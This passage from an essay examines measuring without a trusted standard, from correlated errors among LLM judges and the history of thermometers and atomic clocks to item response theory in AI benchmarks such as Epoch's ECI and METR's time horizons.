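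Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same tendency without using the judge's answers as a key. They had nine judges mark 39 models' free-text answers to 8,707 questions without a reference solution. They also gave the models the same questions as multiple choice, to measure each model's accuracy and how closely its choices matched the judge's beyond what their accuracies would predict. One judge, a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model, marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers correct and 67% of a larger Llama model's. On the multiple-choice version, the small Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

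Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it. The correlation between similarity and score, adjusted for the models' accuracy, ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 across judges. Choosing a judge from another company is not enough to prevent this bias, because models from different companies can make similar mistakes.

The evidence that judges favour their own family is more mixed. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) found that, in pairwise comparisons of responses, every family tested got extra support from its own judge. The effect fell by 61% after adjustment for the probability the judge model assigned to each text, which suggests that much of it comes from judges preferring familiar wording. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), two of three judges slightly favoured their own family, and the third was slightly harsher on its own. *Can Language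 Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (2026) found no consistent own-family advantage with two judges. The last two studies used few judges, and overall preference for a family is a cruder measure than similarity in errors.

### What shared errors do to the estimates

If two out of three evaluators share errors, the accuracy estimates can favour them over the third. Suppose all three are right 70% of the time, but the second copies the first on half the outputs. The first two then agree on 79% of outputs, and each agrees with the third on 58%. From these agreement rates, the calculation estimates that the first two are right 88% of the time and the third about 61%. *Dependence-Aware Label Aggregation for LLM-as-a-Judge via Ising Models* (2026) gives a similar example with two closely related judges, in which wrongly assuming independence reverses the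 predicted label even though each judge's accuracy is known.

A fourth evaluator can help to expose errors shared by just one pair. Four evaluators have six agreement rates but only four accuracies to estimate, so if one pair shares errors, usually no set of four accuracies will fit all six rates. An error that all the evaluators share is harder to find. Suppose the three evaluators whose agreement rates were 74%, 66% and 62% have all learned a mistaken rule that reverses the right verdict on one output in ten. Apart from that, they make independent slips as before. Their agreement rates will be the same, so their estimated accuracies will still be 90%, 80% and 70%, but their true accuracies will be 82%, 74% and 66%. This is a numerical version of the isolation objection, and adding more evaluators who had learned the same rule would not reveal the error.

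Hossain and colleagues' study included three judges from different companies. With an accuracy of 92% and a correlation of 0.56, two such judges would agree on about 93.5% of pairs. From those agreement rates alone, the calculation would put each judge's accuracy at nearly 97%, which implies less than half their actual error rate.

More sophisticated voting does not solve the problem. Kohli tried Dawid and Skene's method, as well as votes weighted by each judge's accuracy. Even with access to the correct answers, these methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel's accuracy and what independent judges would have achieved. *Partial Identification from LLM Prompts* (2026) does not assume that judges are independent, so it can generally give only a range of possible values.

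Another approach is to make errors more independent. *Debiased Inference for AI-Generated Data without Gold-Standard Labels* (2026) recommends using models from different families, giving them different prompts, and preventing human annotators from seeing each other's labels. Hossain and colleagues' results suggest that changing the family or prompt may not be enough. On RewardBench, judges with different prompt styles shared errors just as much as those with the same style, and the strongest models' errors were about as correlated across companies as within one. Strong and weak models shared fewer errors, with a correlation of only 0.07. But a mixed panel of 11 judges was right 91.5% of the time, compared with 93.3% for the three strong judges from different companies, because weak judges add mistakes of their own.

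Hossain and colleagues recommend checking judges on a small set of trusted examples before relying on their agreement. In one test they used 100 human-labelled examples for each of eight datasets. If two judges were each wrong 8% of the time and their errors had a correlation of 0.56, both would be wrong on about five of the 100 examples, compared with fewer than one if their errors were independent. A set of that size could therefore reveal a serious problem, but it would give only a rough estimate of the problem's extent and would miss any mistake the human labellers also made.

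## How temperature and time were measured without a prior standard

Checking an evaluator against trusted examples requires already having some. The people who built the first thermometers had no trusted temperatures to check them against. *Inventing Temperature* (2004), by Hasok Chang, a historian and philosopher of science at Cambridge, is about how they managed without any.

In The HPS Podcast interview *Hasok Chang on 'Epistemic Iteration'*, Chang describes how the problem first struck him. A mercury thermometer gives correct readings only if mercury expands evenly as it gets hotter. One could plot the volume of some mercury against its temperature to see whether the points fall on a straight line, but measuring the temperature requires a thermometer one already trusts. A good theory of heat might predict how mercury expands, but physicists would also need a trustworthy thermometer to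 test the theory.

Papale (2024), in *From the philosophy of measurement to the philosophy of classification*, quotes Chang's general version of the problem, which has four steps:

1. We want to measure a quantity X, such as temperature.
2. We cannot observe X directly, so we infer it from something we can observe, Y, such as the height of a column of mercury.
3. For this we need a law that gives X as a function of Y.
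4. We cannot test the law by experiment, because we would need values of both X and Y, and X is the unknown.

### From sensation to thermometer

People first judged temperature by their own sense of hot and cold. Then they noticed that liquid in a glass tube rose when things felt warmer and sank when they felt colder. A device like this with no numbered scale is called a thermoscope. At first, the only reason to trust it was that it mostly agreed with people's sensations.

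People first accepted the thermoscope because it agreed with their sensations of hot and cold, and later used it to correct those sensations. In an old experiment that Chang describes, someone puts the left hand in hot water and the right hand in cold water, then moves both to a lukewarm bucket. The bucket feels cold to the left hand and warm to the right, but a thermoscope gives a single reading, which gave people a reason to prefer it. Isaac (2019), in *Epistemic Loops and Measurement Realism*, gives the example of caves, which feel colder in summer than in winter but are actually warmer.

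To turn a thermoscope into a thermometer, its makers needed fixed points, events that always happen at the same temperature, so that they could mark the tube at each one and divide the space between. The boiling point of water seemed a good choice but turned out to vary. *How scientists made temperature measurable* (Granados Mateo, 2026) reports that the best thermometers of the 1770s differed by several degrees Fahrenheit on where water boiled, and that the Royal Society appointed a committee in 1776 to resolve the discrepancy. Air pressure explained part of it. The Genevan natural philosopher Jean-André De Luc found that dissolved air was another cause. He shook a flask of water for four weeks to drive the air out, and the water then reached 112.2°C at normal pressure before it boiled explosively.

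Experimenters eventually got steadier results by holding the thermometer in the steam above boiling water and controlling the pressure. Chang says that fixed points of this kind have to be manufactured, and compares them to seedless watermelons, which people can make only because nature allows it.

### Three fluids that agree only at the ends

Two fixed points still do not settle what happens between them. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Chang's book, reproduces the readings he reports for thermometers filled with three different liquids:

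| Mercury | Alcohol | Water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25 | 22 | 5 |
| 50 | 44 | 26 |
| 75 | 70 | 57 |
| 100 | 100 | 100 |

The three thermometers agree at 0 and 100 because their makers put those marks at the freezing and boiling points of water. In a bath where the mercury thermometer reads 50, the alcohol thermometer reads 44 and the water thermometer 26. A supporter of any one liquid can say that the other two expand unevenly, and nothing in the table shows who is right.

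Anyone who thinks that temperature is a real property, and that at most one of these thermometers measures it correctly, has to find out which one, if any, does. Others can avoid the dispute by treating "mercury temperature" and "water temperature" as different quantities, or by choosing a fluid by convention.

De Luc tried to produce known temperatures without relying on a thermometer. He reasoned that mixing equal amounts of water at the freezing and boiling points must give a temperature halfway between the two. On his scale water froze at 0 and boiled at 80, so the mixture should be at 40. A mercury thermometer read 38.6, one filled with olive oil 37.8, one with alcohol 33.7 and one with water 19.2. Mercury came closest, and De Luc concluded that nature had surely given it to us for making thermometers.

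De Luc's reasoning assumes that a given amount of water needs the same heat for each degree it warms. Other theorists of the time disagreed. John Dalton's theory implied that the mixtures were hotter than De Luc had calculated, while René-Just Haüy's implied that they were colder. To test the assumption, they would have had to measure degrees, so De Luc's method had only replaced an assumption about mercury with one about water.

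### Regnault's test

In the 1840s the French experimenter Henri Victor Regnault tested whether thermometers of one type agreed with each other when he varied how they were made. If they did not, that type could not be a good standard. This was easier than determining which fluid gave the true temperature, a question he set aside.

Regnault compared mercury thermometers made from different kinds of glass with an air thermometer, which indicates temperature by the pressure of trapped air. When the air thermometer read 250°C, four of the mercury thermometers read 250.05, 251.44, 251.85 and 253.00°C. When it read 350°C, two of them read 354.00 and 360.50°C. He then compared two air thermometers, one filled with air about three quarters as dense as the air in the other. Their readings never differed by more than 0.3 degrees up to 340°C.

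The test relies on very little theory. It assumes what Chang calls the principle of single value, that a real physical property cannot have two different values in the same situation, but it doesn't need De Luc's assumption about water or any view about what heat is. Chang thinks that neither logic nor experience can prove this principle and that it could conceivably be false, but that people cannot accept anything that violates it as real.

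Regnault used mercury thermometers inside his air thermometers to measure the temperature of the air in some thin connecting tubes, although he was about to reject mercury. The tubes held so little air that an error there would hardly have changed the result, and mercury thermometers agreed well with each other at moderate temperatures. He was also testing whether the final readings agreed, and a serious fault in the mercury would probably have made them disagree.

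Thermometers that agree can still all be wrong. If one workshop made a dozen water thermometers from the same batch of glass, they would presumably agree very closely, and all would read 26 where mercury reads 50. The agreement among Regnault's air thermometers is more impressive because he varied the air's density, which might well have affected the readings. Even so, air may expand unevenly in the same way at every density.

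Regnault was also somewhat lucky, because if mercury thermometers had passed his test too while still disagreeing with air thermometers, he could not have used it to choose between them. Not every gas behaved like air. When he compared an air thermometer with one filled with sulfuric acid gas, they differed by almost 3 degrees at around 320°C.

Once physicists had a second kind of thermometer, they could easily avoid some circular tests. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* discusses an example from Franklin and colleagues in which someone uses a mercury thermometer to test whether objects expand when heated. This seems circular because the thermometer itself works by expansion. But the experimenter can first calibrate it against a gas thermometer that keeps the gas at constant volume and measures pressure. The mercury thermometer's readings can then be justified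 without assuming the law under test. The gas thermometer rests on its own assumptions, so this method can remove circularity from individual tests but not from all of them at once.

### Epistemic iteration

Chang calls the whole process epistemic iteration. He defines it as creating successive stages of knowledge, each building on the one before, to better achieve certain goals of inquiry. People start from a standard they know to be imperfect, use it to investigate, and then improve the standard with what they have learned.

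This can have two results, according to NYU's notes on a later chapter. Enrichment makes the existing system more precise or extends it without rejecting it, as when people put numbers on a thermoscope. Self-correction changes part of what people accepted at the start, as when they learned from the thermoscope that their sense of touch could be wrong. Chang compares this to examining his scratched glasses while wearing them, since he can still see well enough through them to make out the scratches.

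The measurement of mercury's freezing point is an example of enrichment where the old instruments fail. Granados Mateo describes how Henry Cavendish, to find it, had to assume that mercury kept contracting regularly until it froze. Nobody had proved this, but it extended what people knew about mercury at ordinary temperatures. Later, Claude Pouillet made a freezing mixture of solid carbon dioxide and ether and used an air thermometer, alcohol thermometers and an electrical device made from bismuth and copper. The results converged on about −40°C, although there was no secure basis for trusting any of these instruments at such temperatures.

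Something similar happened with high temperatures. The potter Josiah Wedgwood measured the heat of furnaces by how much pieces of clay shrank. His critics preferred other methods, such as timing how a hot object cooled. According to NYU's notes, Chang concludes that each rival method was as poorly established as Wedgwood's, and that their main strength was their agreement with each other.

The notes also describe a problem Daniel Fahrenheit had when he mixed liquids to find the temperature of the mixture. The vessel's own temperature affected the result. To avoid this, he would have needed a vessel already at the temperature of the mixture, which was what he was trying to find. Chang suggests starting with a vessel at a temperature halfway between those of the two liquids, measuring the mixture, and repeating the experiment with the vessel at the temperature just measured.

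Suppose 100 grams of water at 20°C goes into a vessel with 300 grams at 60°C. Without any influence from the vessel, the mixture would be at 50°C. If the vessel absorbs as much heat per degree as 100 grams of water, and starts at 40°C, the mixture will be at

(100 × 20 + 300 × 60 + 100 × 40)/500 = 48°C.

If the experimenter starts again with the vessel at 48°C, the result is 49.6°C, and the next attempt gives 49.92°C. Each round removes four fifths of the remaining error, although the experimenter never knows the right answer in advance.

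### A comparison with Newton's method

Chang's idea resembles Newton's method, which finds a number for which a function *f* equals zero by starting with a guess *x* and repeatedly replacing it with *x* − *f*(*x*)/*f*′(*x*), where *f*′ is the function's slope. To find the square root of 2, *f*(*x*) is *x*² − 2, and the rule replaces *x* with the average of *x* and 2/*x*.

| Round | Guess | Guess squared |
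|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 2.25 |
| 2 | 1.416667 | 2.006944 |
| 3 | 1.414216 | 2.000006 |

As with temperature, the procedure can start from a poor guess, and each result becomes the starting point for the next round. But some guesses ruin it. A guess of 0 requires dividing by zero, and a guess of −1 leads to the negative root. Chang accepts that epistemic iteration may fail too, and calls alchemy a "glorious dead end". He also thinks people who start from one tradition can develop it in several competing directions.

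The comparison fails because the last column has no counterpart in the history of thermometers. Anyone can square a guess and see how close the result is to 2, without knowing how the guess was made. Suppose someone misremembers the rule and averages *x* with 3/*x* instead of 2/*x*. Starting from 1, they get 2, then 1.75, then 1.732143. These guesses converge just as smoothly, and they can see the mistake only by squaring the last one, which gives about 3.

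A physicist in 1850 had no check on a temperature reading comparable to squaring a proposed square root. If Fahrenheit's thermometer had read 2 degrees too high throughout, the procedure with the vessel would have settled on 52 instead of 50, and just as steadily. Repeating a procedure until the results stop changing removes errors that the procedure can reduce, such as the one caused by the vessel, but not errors that are the same in every round.

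### Clocks and Coordinated Universal Time

Nobody can directly compare one swing of a pendulum clock with the next to see if they last equally long, because the first is over when the second begins. Papale quotes Hans Reichenbach, who pointed out in the 1920s that appealing to the laws of motion does not solve this, because physicists got those laws from observations with clocks they had assumed were regular. Reichenbach concluded that the equality of successive periods is a matter of definition and that all such definitions are equally admissible.

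According to the Stanford Encyclopedia entry, this answer makes the choice of a standard arbitrary and permanent, whereas people choose standards for empirical reasons and replace them with ones they consider better. Bas van Fraassen added that nobody could introduce such a definition without some earlier ways of measuring time. He accepts that observation can show whether two clocks keep in step. But suppose all the clocks of one type keep in step, and so do all those of another type, while the two types drift apart. He holds that no fact determines which type runs evenly.

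The modern standard is Coordinated Universal Time, or UTC, which the philosopher Eran Tal has studied in detail. Metrologists, the specialists who maintain measurement standards, define the second as 9,192,631,770 periods of the radiation from a particular transition in the caesium-133 atom. Isaac, who summarises Tal's study, specifies that the atom must be at absolute zero. No real clock contains such an atom, so metrologists get from the definition to UTC in several steps:

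1. They run caesium clocks at a higher temperature and use physical models to calculate how much this and other disturbances changed the frequency. Then they correct for it.
2. Because these clocks are too complex to run continuously, they use them to calibrate simpler atomic clocks.
3. They collect readings from clocks around the world and calculate a weighted average afterwards. The clocks that fitted earlier results best get the most weight.
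4. They adjust the average further to obtain international atomic time, and add an occasional leap second to keep UTC in step with the Earth's rotation.

As a simplified example, suppose that after a month clock B is 2 nanoseconds ahead of clock A, and clock C is 30 ahead of A. With equal weights, the average would be about 10.7 nanoseconds ahead of A. But if A and B get 45% of the weight each because they have been steadier in the past, the average is 0.45 × 2 + 0.10 × 30 = 3.9 nanoseconds ahead of A. Measured against that average, A was 3.9 nanoseconds slow and C was 26.1 fast. Nobody could have known this during the month, because the standard did not exist yet.

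This weighting looks worryingly circular. C gets little weight because it disagrees with A and B, and its low weight then makes it look even worse. If A and B had the same fault and were drifting together, C might be the best clock of the three. No one could detect this from the average alone, just as no one could detect an error shared by every evaluator from agreement rates alone. Comparisons with the corrected caesium clocks offer some protection, as does using clocks that work differently, because they are less likely to share a fault. BIPM's *Equipment and source of UTC(k) of the laboratories contributing to TAI*, its 2025 list of contributors to international atomic time, covers hydrogen masers and clocks based on caesium, rubidium, strontium and ytterbium.

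*Caesium Seconds* (2020), a post on a course blog, quotes Tal's warning that UTC is "not an estimator of a mind-independent parameter", such as a true time that the clocks only approximate. In his view, the weighting of the clocks shows real empirical knowledge, but mainly about how instruments behave. He also thinks it is a mistake to try to divide a standard's stability into a part that people contributed and a part that came from nature.

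Tal does not think metrologists can make any clocks they like stable. He imagines them applying the same algorithm to human pulses instead of atomic clocks. Pulse rates vary so much that, whatever weights the metrologists chose, the corrections would amount to at least a few hours every month, compared with a few nanoseconds for atomic clocks.

### Whether better measurement is closer to the truth

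Chang and van Fraassen both reject judging this progress by whether measurements have moved closer to the true values. To say how far a thermometer of 1772 was from the true temperature, someone would need access to the true temperature apart from any thermometer. Van Fraassen calls this an "impossible god-like view". Chang grants that truth may be the ultimate aim of science but says that people cannot use it as a criterion. For him, progress consists in improving on qualities that people can judge, such as a standard's consistency, precision and scope.

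Modern theory supports Regnault's choice of air, because it holds that the pressure of a thin gas is very nearly proportional to absolute temperature. Van Fraassen calls judging the past by current knowledge the view "from above", and judging it by the reasons people had at the time the view "from within". He thinks the process is reasonable from either view, and appears unjustified only to someone who wants a starting point without presuppositions. That is a fair answer to a foundationalist. But the view from above relies on theories that physicists tested with later versions of the same thermometers, so it cannot provide the independent access to true values that Chang and van Fraassen say is missing.

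The argument is convincing about criteria, but it does not rule out improvements in measurement as evidence about truth. A detective who never sees a crime cannot compare his theory with the event, but a footprint may still support the theory. Chang sometimes claims more than his argument shows, as when he writes that truth as correspondence to reality is "beyond our reach".

Chang later proposed a different notion of truth, on which a statement is true in given circumstances if believing it is necessary for some coherent activity. El Mawas (2021), in *Probing ‘operational coherence’ in Hasok Chang’s pragmatic realism*, explains that on this account it was true for eighteenth-century chemists that air could contain phlogiston, a substance they believed escaped from burning things, because Joseph Priestley's successful experiments depended on the idea. El Mawas objects that Chang treats coherence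 as neither necessary nor sufficient for success, so it is too weak to show that people are right about something in the world. El Mawas proposes tying coherence to systematic success, and sees no reason why someone who studies scientific practice could not also keep the notion of truth as correspondence.

### Isaac's reply

Isaac accepts nearly all of this history. He agrees that theory and measurement develop together, and that nobody can judge accuracy by comparing readings with true values. But he argues that measurement still reveals something about the world beyond human interests, because two features of successful measurement are possible only if the world is a certain way.

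One is convergence, in which methods that rest on different theoretical assumptions arrive at the same value. Isaac's main case is Avogadro's constant, the number of particles in a mole, which is the chemist's standard amount of a substance (about 12 grams of carbon, for example). In the early twentieth century physicists measured it in very different ways:

- Jean Perrin studied Brownian motion, the jittering of tiny grains in a liquid, and used Einstein's theory of how molecules cause it.
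- Robert Millikan measured the charge of a single electron by watching drops of oil, with the help of a theory of how spheres move through a fluid.
- Others used the radiation from hot bodies or the blue of the sky, together with theories of how light behaves.

Millikan divided the charge of a mole of electrons, known from chemistry, by the charge of one electron. The first is about 96,485 coulombs and the second about 1.602 × 10⁻¹⁹ coulombs, which gives about 6.02 × 10²³ electrons in a mole. The jittering that Perrin used as evidence only disturbed Millikan's drops, so an error in the theory of Brownian motion would have affected the two results very differently.

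All these methods assumed that matter consists of particles, so Isaac does not count their agreement as independent evidence for particles. But none of them assumed the value they agreed on. He concludes that their agreement is evidence of an objective feature of the world, and that differences in theory can explain only the small remaining discrepancies.

The other feature he describes is precision, or how closely repeated measurements agree. Around the end of the nineteenth century, by his account, physicists measured Avogadro's constant and the electron's charge to two or three significant figures, and different methods often agreed only on the order of magnitude. By 1911 Millikan was reporting four figures for both, and by 2014 there were at least nine for Avogadro's constant and eleven for the charge. People can choose to look for more decimal places, but that choice doesn't make repeated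 measurements agree on them.

Isaac thinks scientists can revise categories to fit their findings but cannot revise numbers in the same way. When biologists found that guinea pigs did not fit their idea of a rodent well, they could widen the category or leave guinea pigs out. Astronomers had a similar choice with Pluto. A physicist whose thermometers read 354 and 360.5 cannot decide that these are the same number. The distances between numbers were fixed before anyone used them to measure temperature, so nobody can adjust them to make the results look better.

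He calls his position fixed-point realism. On this view, successful measurements truly represent stable points in the world, such as the boiling point of water or the freezing point of oxygen, and the pattern of distances between them. Theories about what temperature is may change completely without affecting those points or that pattern.

A coherentist can object that researchers help to produce the convergence. They drop vessels that give erratic boiling points, reject mercury at high temperatures and give unstable clocks less weight. If they keep only what agrees, the convergence is unsurprising. Isaac answers that they can select for stability only if there is some to find. Tal's example of pulse clocks supports Isaac, because the same selection does not make them stable, though Tal draws a different conclusion about UTC. Selection is a more serious worry when researchers know the expected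 value and stop looking for mistakes once they reach it. Any reply to that worry depends on the details of each experiment.

Isaac's claim about distances seems harder to defend than his claim about stable points. Suppose that mercury thermometers always agreed with each other to three decimal places, and that water thermometers did too. Both types would show that a certain wax melts at a fixed point. But if mercury thermometers read 50 at that point and water thermometers read 26, they would disagree about whether it was halfway between freezing and boiling. More precision would not resolve this. Only convergence between different kinds of thermometer, or a theory that explains why one kind is better, could settle the distances. Avogadro's constant is an unusually favourable example because it is in effect a count of particles, and a count has no scale that two people could stretch differently.

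Timekeeping also involves more than averaging that discards disagreement. Isaac points out that metrologists keep UTC tied to the behaviour of caesium, which they know about from many kinds of measurement. He admits in a footnote that UTC may not count as measurement, because the length of a second is set by definition and the purpose of UTC is to coordinate activities around the world.

Experiments can no longer correct the value of Avogadro's constant, because since 2019 it has been exact by definition, as have the other constants on which the basic units now rest. Metrologists could fix it without much risk because earlier measurements agreed closely. If a future experiment seemed to give a different value, they would look for the fault elsewhere, perhaps in how the experimenter had realised the unit of mass. They could still decide to replace the definition, as they have replaced earlier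 ones.

### How far the reply covers right-or-wrong labels

Isaac does not count classification as measurement. He gives the example of a teacher who assigns numbers to students. If the numbers stand for the first letters of their names, with 1 for A and 3 for B, the teacher could just as well use 7 and 15, because the distances between the numbers mean nothing. If they stand for height, a student who is twice as tall as another in centimetres is also twice as tall in inches. Most answer keys for AI systems are like the numbers assigned to letters. "Harmful" and "harmless", or options A to D, are categories, and coding them as numbers does not create a distance between them.

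The problem Chang described also arises for categories. Papale argues this from biology, where researchers have disagreed about where a newly identified group of microbes belongs in the tree of life. To classify organisms by ancestry, they have to infer ancestry from traits or genes, which requires assumptions about how these evolve. Benchmark makers who want to label outputs as harmful likewise need an observable sign of harm and a reason to think it is a good sign.

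Isaac's appeal to convergence partly carries over to AI evaluation. If every four-figure value were equally likely, two unrelated methods would produce the same one about once in 9,000 attempts. Two evaluators who each answer "harmful" or "harmless" at random would agree on a single output half the time, but on 13 outputs in a row only about once in 8,000 attempts. A long enough list of labels can therefore be as hard to match by chance as a precise number. The evaluators' methods must also rest on different assumptions, as Perrin's and Millikan's did, and language models trained on similar text often make the same mistakes.

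His argument from precision applies much less well to AI evaluation, because people can redraw categories. Suppose evaluators keep disagreeing about replies that mention the dose of a medicine. The developer could rule that every such reply is harmful, and the evaluators would then agree more often. The ruling might be sensible, but the extra agreement would not mean that anyone had learned more about harm. A physicist has no comparable way to make readings of 354 and 360.5 agree.

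A benchmark score measures how often a system's outputs match the answer key, but it does not test the key itself. If the outputs match on 8,427 of 10,000 items, the score is 84.27%, and it may be the same on every run. If the benchmark's makers later changed 200 labels, the score could move by up to 2 percentage points, although the system had not changed.

Isaac's reply applies best when a category depends on a measured quantity and a threshold that people set beforehand. If "ripe" means at least 10% sugar, whether a melon is ripe is a right-or-wrong question, but the two laboratories in Lyon and Leeds could not make their labels agree by redefining the word. They would have to measure the sugar, and different ways of measuring it should converge. Only melons very close to 10% would stay doubtful. "Harmful" and "helpful" usually don't depend on such a quantity, so benchmark makers have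 to defend their labels on other grounds. Some developers instead use statistics to turn many right-or-wrong results into positions on a single scale, which raises the question of whether the distances on that scale mean anything.

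## Model scores and test difficulties estimated from the same results

Item response theory is the usual statistical method for placing right-or-wrong results on a scale. Educational testers developed it to compare students who had taken different exams. Analysts use the same set of answers to estimate both the ability of each test-taker and the difficulty of each item. If a model fails an item, the model may be weak or the item may be hard. Analysts judge which by looking at how the model did on other items and how other models did on that one.

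### The Rasch model

In the simplest version, the Rasch model, the chance that a model gets an item right is

1/(1 + exp(−(ability − difficulty))).

When a model's ability equals an item's difficulty, the model has a 50% chance of answering correctly. Suppose models A, B and C have abilities of 0, 1 and 2, and each attempts three items many times.

| | Item 1 (difficulty 0) | Item 2 (difficulty 1) | Item 3 (difficulty 2) |
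|---|---|---|---|
| Model A (ability 0) | 50% | 27% | 12% |
| Model B (ability 1) | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Model C (ability 2) | 88% | 73% | 50% |

Adding 100 to all six abilities and difficulties would leave every percentage the same, because the formula uses only the difference between ability and difficulty. The results therefore cannot determine where zero is, so an analyst has to choose, for instance by setting the average difficulty to zero.

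With the Rasch model, an analyst can find how much harder one test item is than another without knowing how able any of the AI models are. This avoids the apparent circularity of estimating abilities and difficulties together, where each seems to be needed to find the other. The calculation uses only the cases in which an AI model gets one of items 1 and 2 right and the other wrong. Model A got item 1 right in 73% of these cases, and so did model C, which is much stronger, because ability cancels out of the calculation. *AI Measurement Science*, a textbook by Sang Truong and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford, lists this property, called specific objectivity, among the reasons for the Rasch model's special status.

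The cancellation works only if the answers follow the formula. Analysts can partly check this, because the formula implies that stronger models do better on every item.

### Items that strong models fail

Suppose a fourth item has two possible answers, and models A, B and C match the answer key 73%, 50% and 27% of the time. The average is 50%, the same as for item 2, so the number of right answers would not look unusual. But the Rasch model predicts 27%, 50% and 73%. An obvious explanation is that the key has the wrong answer for this item, since reversing it would produce exactly the predicted results.

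Suppose an item reads: "A boy and his mother are in a car crash. The surgeon, who is the boy's father, says, 'I can't operate on him, he's my son.' Is the surgeon the boy's father or his mother?" In a well-known riddle, the father is in the car and the surgeon is the mother. A strong model may have learned the riddle and answer "mother", while a weak model that has not learned it copies "father" from the text. The strong model would be marked wrong and the weak one right, as can happen with a miskeyed item, but here the key is correct. Changing the key to "mother" would make the item fit the rest of the test but would make its keyed answer false.

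*Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) says that bad items break the intended logic of the measurement and so are typically less coherent with the rest of the test. It also warns that many measures of item quality work well only when their assumptions hold, so an item may be bad under one statistical model and acceptable under another. The surgeon item fits badly if the other items mostly test recall. If the benchmark's makers wanted to measure careful reading, they may need more items like it.

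For this reason, researchers mostly use such flags to decide what to inspect. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses patterns in models' responses to select questions for expert review. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) states that its flags guide review but do not confirm defects.

*BioEVAL* (2026) presents a benchmark for bioengineering. The researchers tested 21 models on 380 multiple-choice questions, then had experts examine the 20 questions that the fewest models got right and 20 that every model got right. Selecting questions this way is cruder than comparing strong models with weak ones, but it has the same ambiguity, because a question that nearly every model fails may be faulty or just hard.

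The reviewers decided that two of the 40 questions should be removed and that 19 needed revision. The researchers withheld all 21 and recalculated the scores on the remaining 359 from the models' original responses. Extreme results were a good reason to inspect a question, but the reviewers found no need to change 19 of the 40. Because the audit covered only questions with extreme results, it cannot show how common faults were among the other 340.

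### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks. Its Epoch Capabilities Index, or ECI, combines scores from 41 of them, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*. Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula for the score a model should get on a benchmark:

1/(1 + exp(−slope × (capability − difficulty))).

Each model has a capability, and each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope. The slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model needs about 35 more points of capability to raise its expected score on WeirdML from 20% to 80%, but only about 13 to do the same on ARC-AGI.

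Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes at once. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) announced a version that gives a range of plausible values for each. The estimates use only benchmark scores, not release dates, computing power or the developer's name.

Doubling every capability and difficulty while halving every slope changes no prediction, so the data don't determine the size of a point, which has to be set by convention, as the zero does. Epoch first sets the difficulties to add up to zero and the slopes to multiply to one. It then rescales the results so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from 2024, is at 130 and GPT-5, from 2025, is at 150. Epoch also allows only positive slopes, because otherwise the data would also fit a mirror-image solution, as with the evaluators whose agreement rates fitted both high and low accuracies.

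The two anchor models set the scale as the freezing and boiling points of water do for a thermometer, but nobody has checked that the anchors are stable. Their scores are fixed by definition, so they have no uncertainty. If new results change Epoch's estimate of an anchor's ability, the other models' scores change instead. In a simplified example, if Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 1 before rescaling, GPT-5 at 3 and a newer model at 4, the newer model's ECI is 130 + 20 × (4 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 160. If further tests then put GPT-5 at 3.2, the newer model's ECI falls to about 157, although nobody has retested it.

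Epoch AI's *FAQ* confirms that Epoch may revisit the anchors and that a model's score may shift slightly even when its own data have not changed. For example, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a score of 166, while another Epoch page from September 2026 gives 167.

The estimated difficulty of a new benchmark is especially likely to change. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, warns that the newest benchmarks probably looked harder than they were, because few models had done well on them. When scores are close to zero, small differences between them change the estimate a lot. On a benchmark with 100 questions and a slope of 0.1, one more right answer lowers the estimated difficulty by about 7 points if it takes a model from 1% to 2%, but by only 0.4 points if it takes the model from 50%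 to 51%. Scores from later, stronger models make the estimate more stable.

### METR's time horizon

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, bases the difficulty of each task on how long it takes a skilled person, which METR measures or estimates. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts that the model will succeed half the time. A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a skilled person two hours, not to how long the model works alone. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents typically finish the tasks they complete several times faster than people do.

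METR (2026), in a post on its modelling assumptions, gives the chance of success as

1/(1 + exp(−β × (log *h* − log *t*))),

where *t* is the time the task takes a person, *h* is the model's horizon and β is the steepness of its curve. This is very similar to Epoch's formula, with log *h* as the ability and log *t* as the difficulty. But METR fixes *t* before the fit and estimates *h* and β separately for each model. Adding a new model therefore doesn't change the horizon of an old one.

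Where possible, METR pays people to attempt a task and uses the geometric mean of their successful times as the task's length, so times of two and eight hours give a length of four hours. If it has no successful attempt, it usually relies on an estimate. METR (2026), which announced Time Horizon 1.1 in January, reported that people's times had been measured for only five of the collection's 31 tasks of eight hours or more.

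METR later compared estimates with measured times on tasks that had both, and concluded that about 80% of estimates fall within a factor of four of the true length. A task estimated at 12 hours might take anywhere from 3 to 48. These errors probably inflate the horizons of the strongest models, because the tasks with the longest listed times are disproportionately ones whose times are too high.

### The correction of March 2026

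On 3 March 2026 METR corrected a mistake in its fitting program, a penalty that grew with the square of β and made every curve slightly too shallow. For strong models, a shallower curve gives a longer horizon. Suppose a model succeeds on 80% of four-hour tasks, and there are too few longer tasks to show where its success rate drops to half. The curve reaches 50% at 16 hours if β is 1, but at 12.7 hours if β is 1.2.

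The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with less effect on earlier ones, although the tasks, human times and model outputs stayed the same. METR then tried other reasonable curves, which lowered recent horizons by up to 35%, so the choice of curve can change the estimates more than the mistake did.

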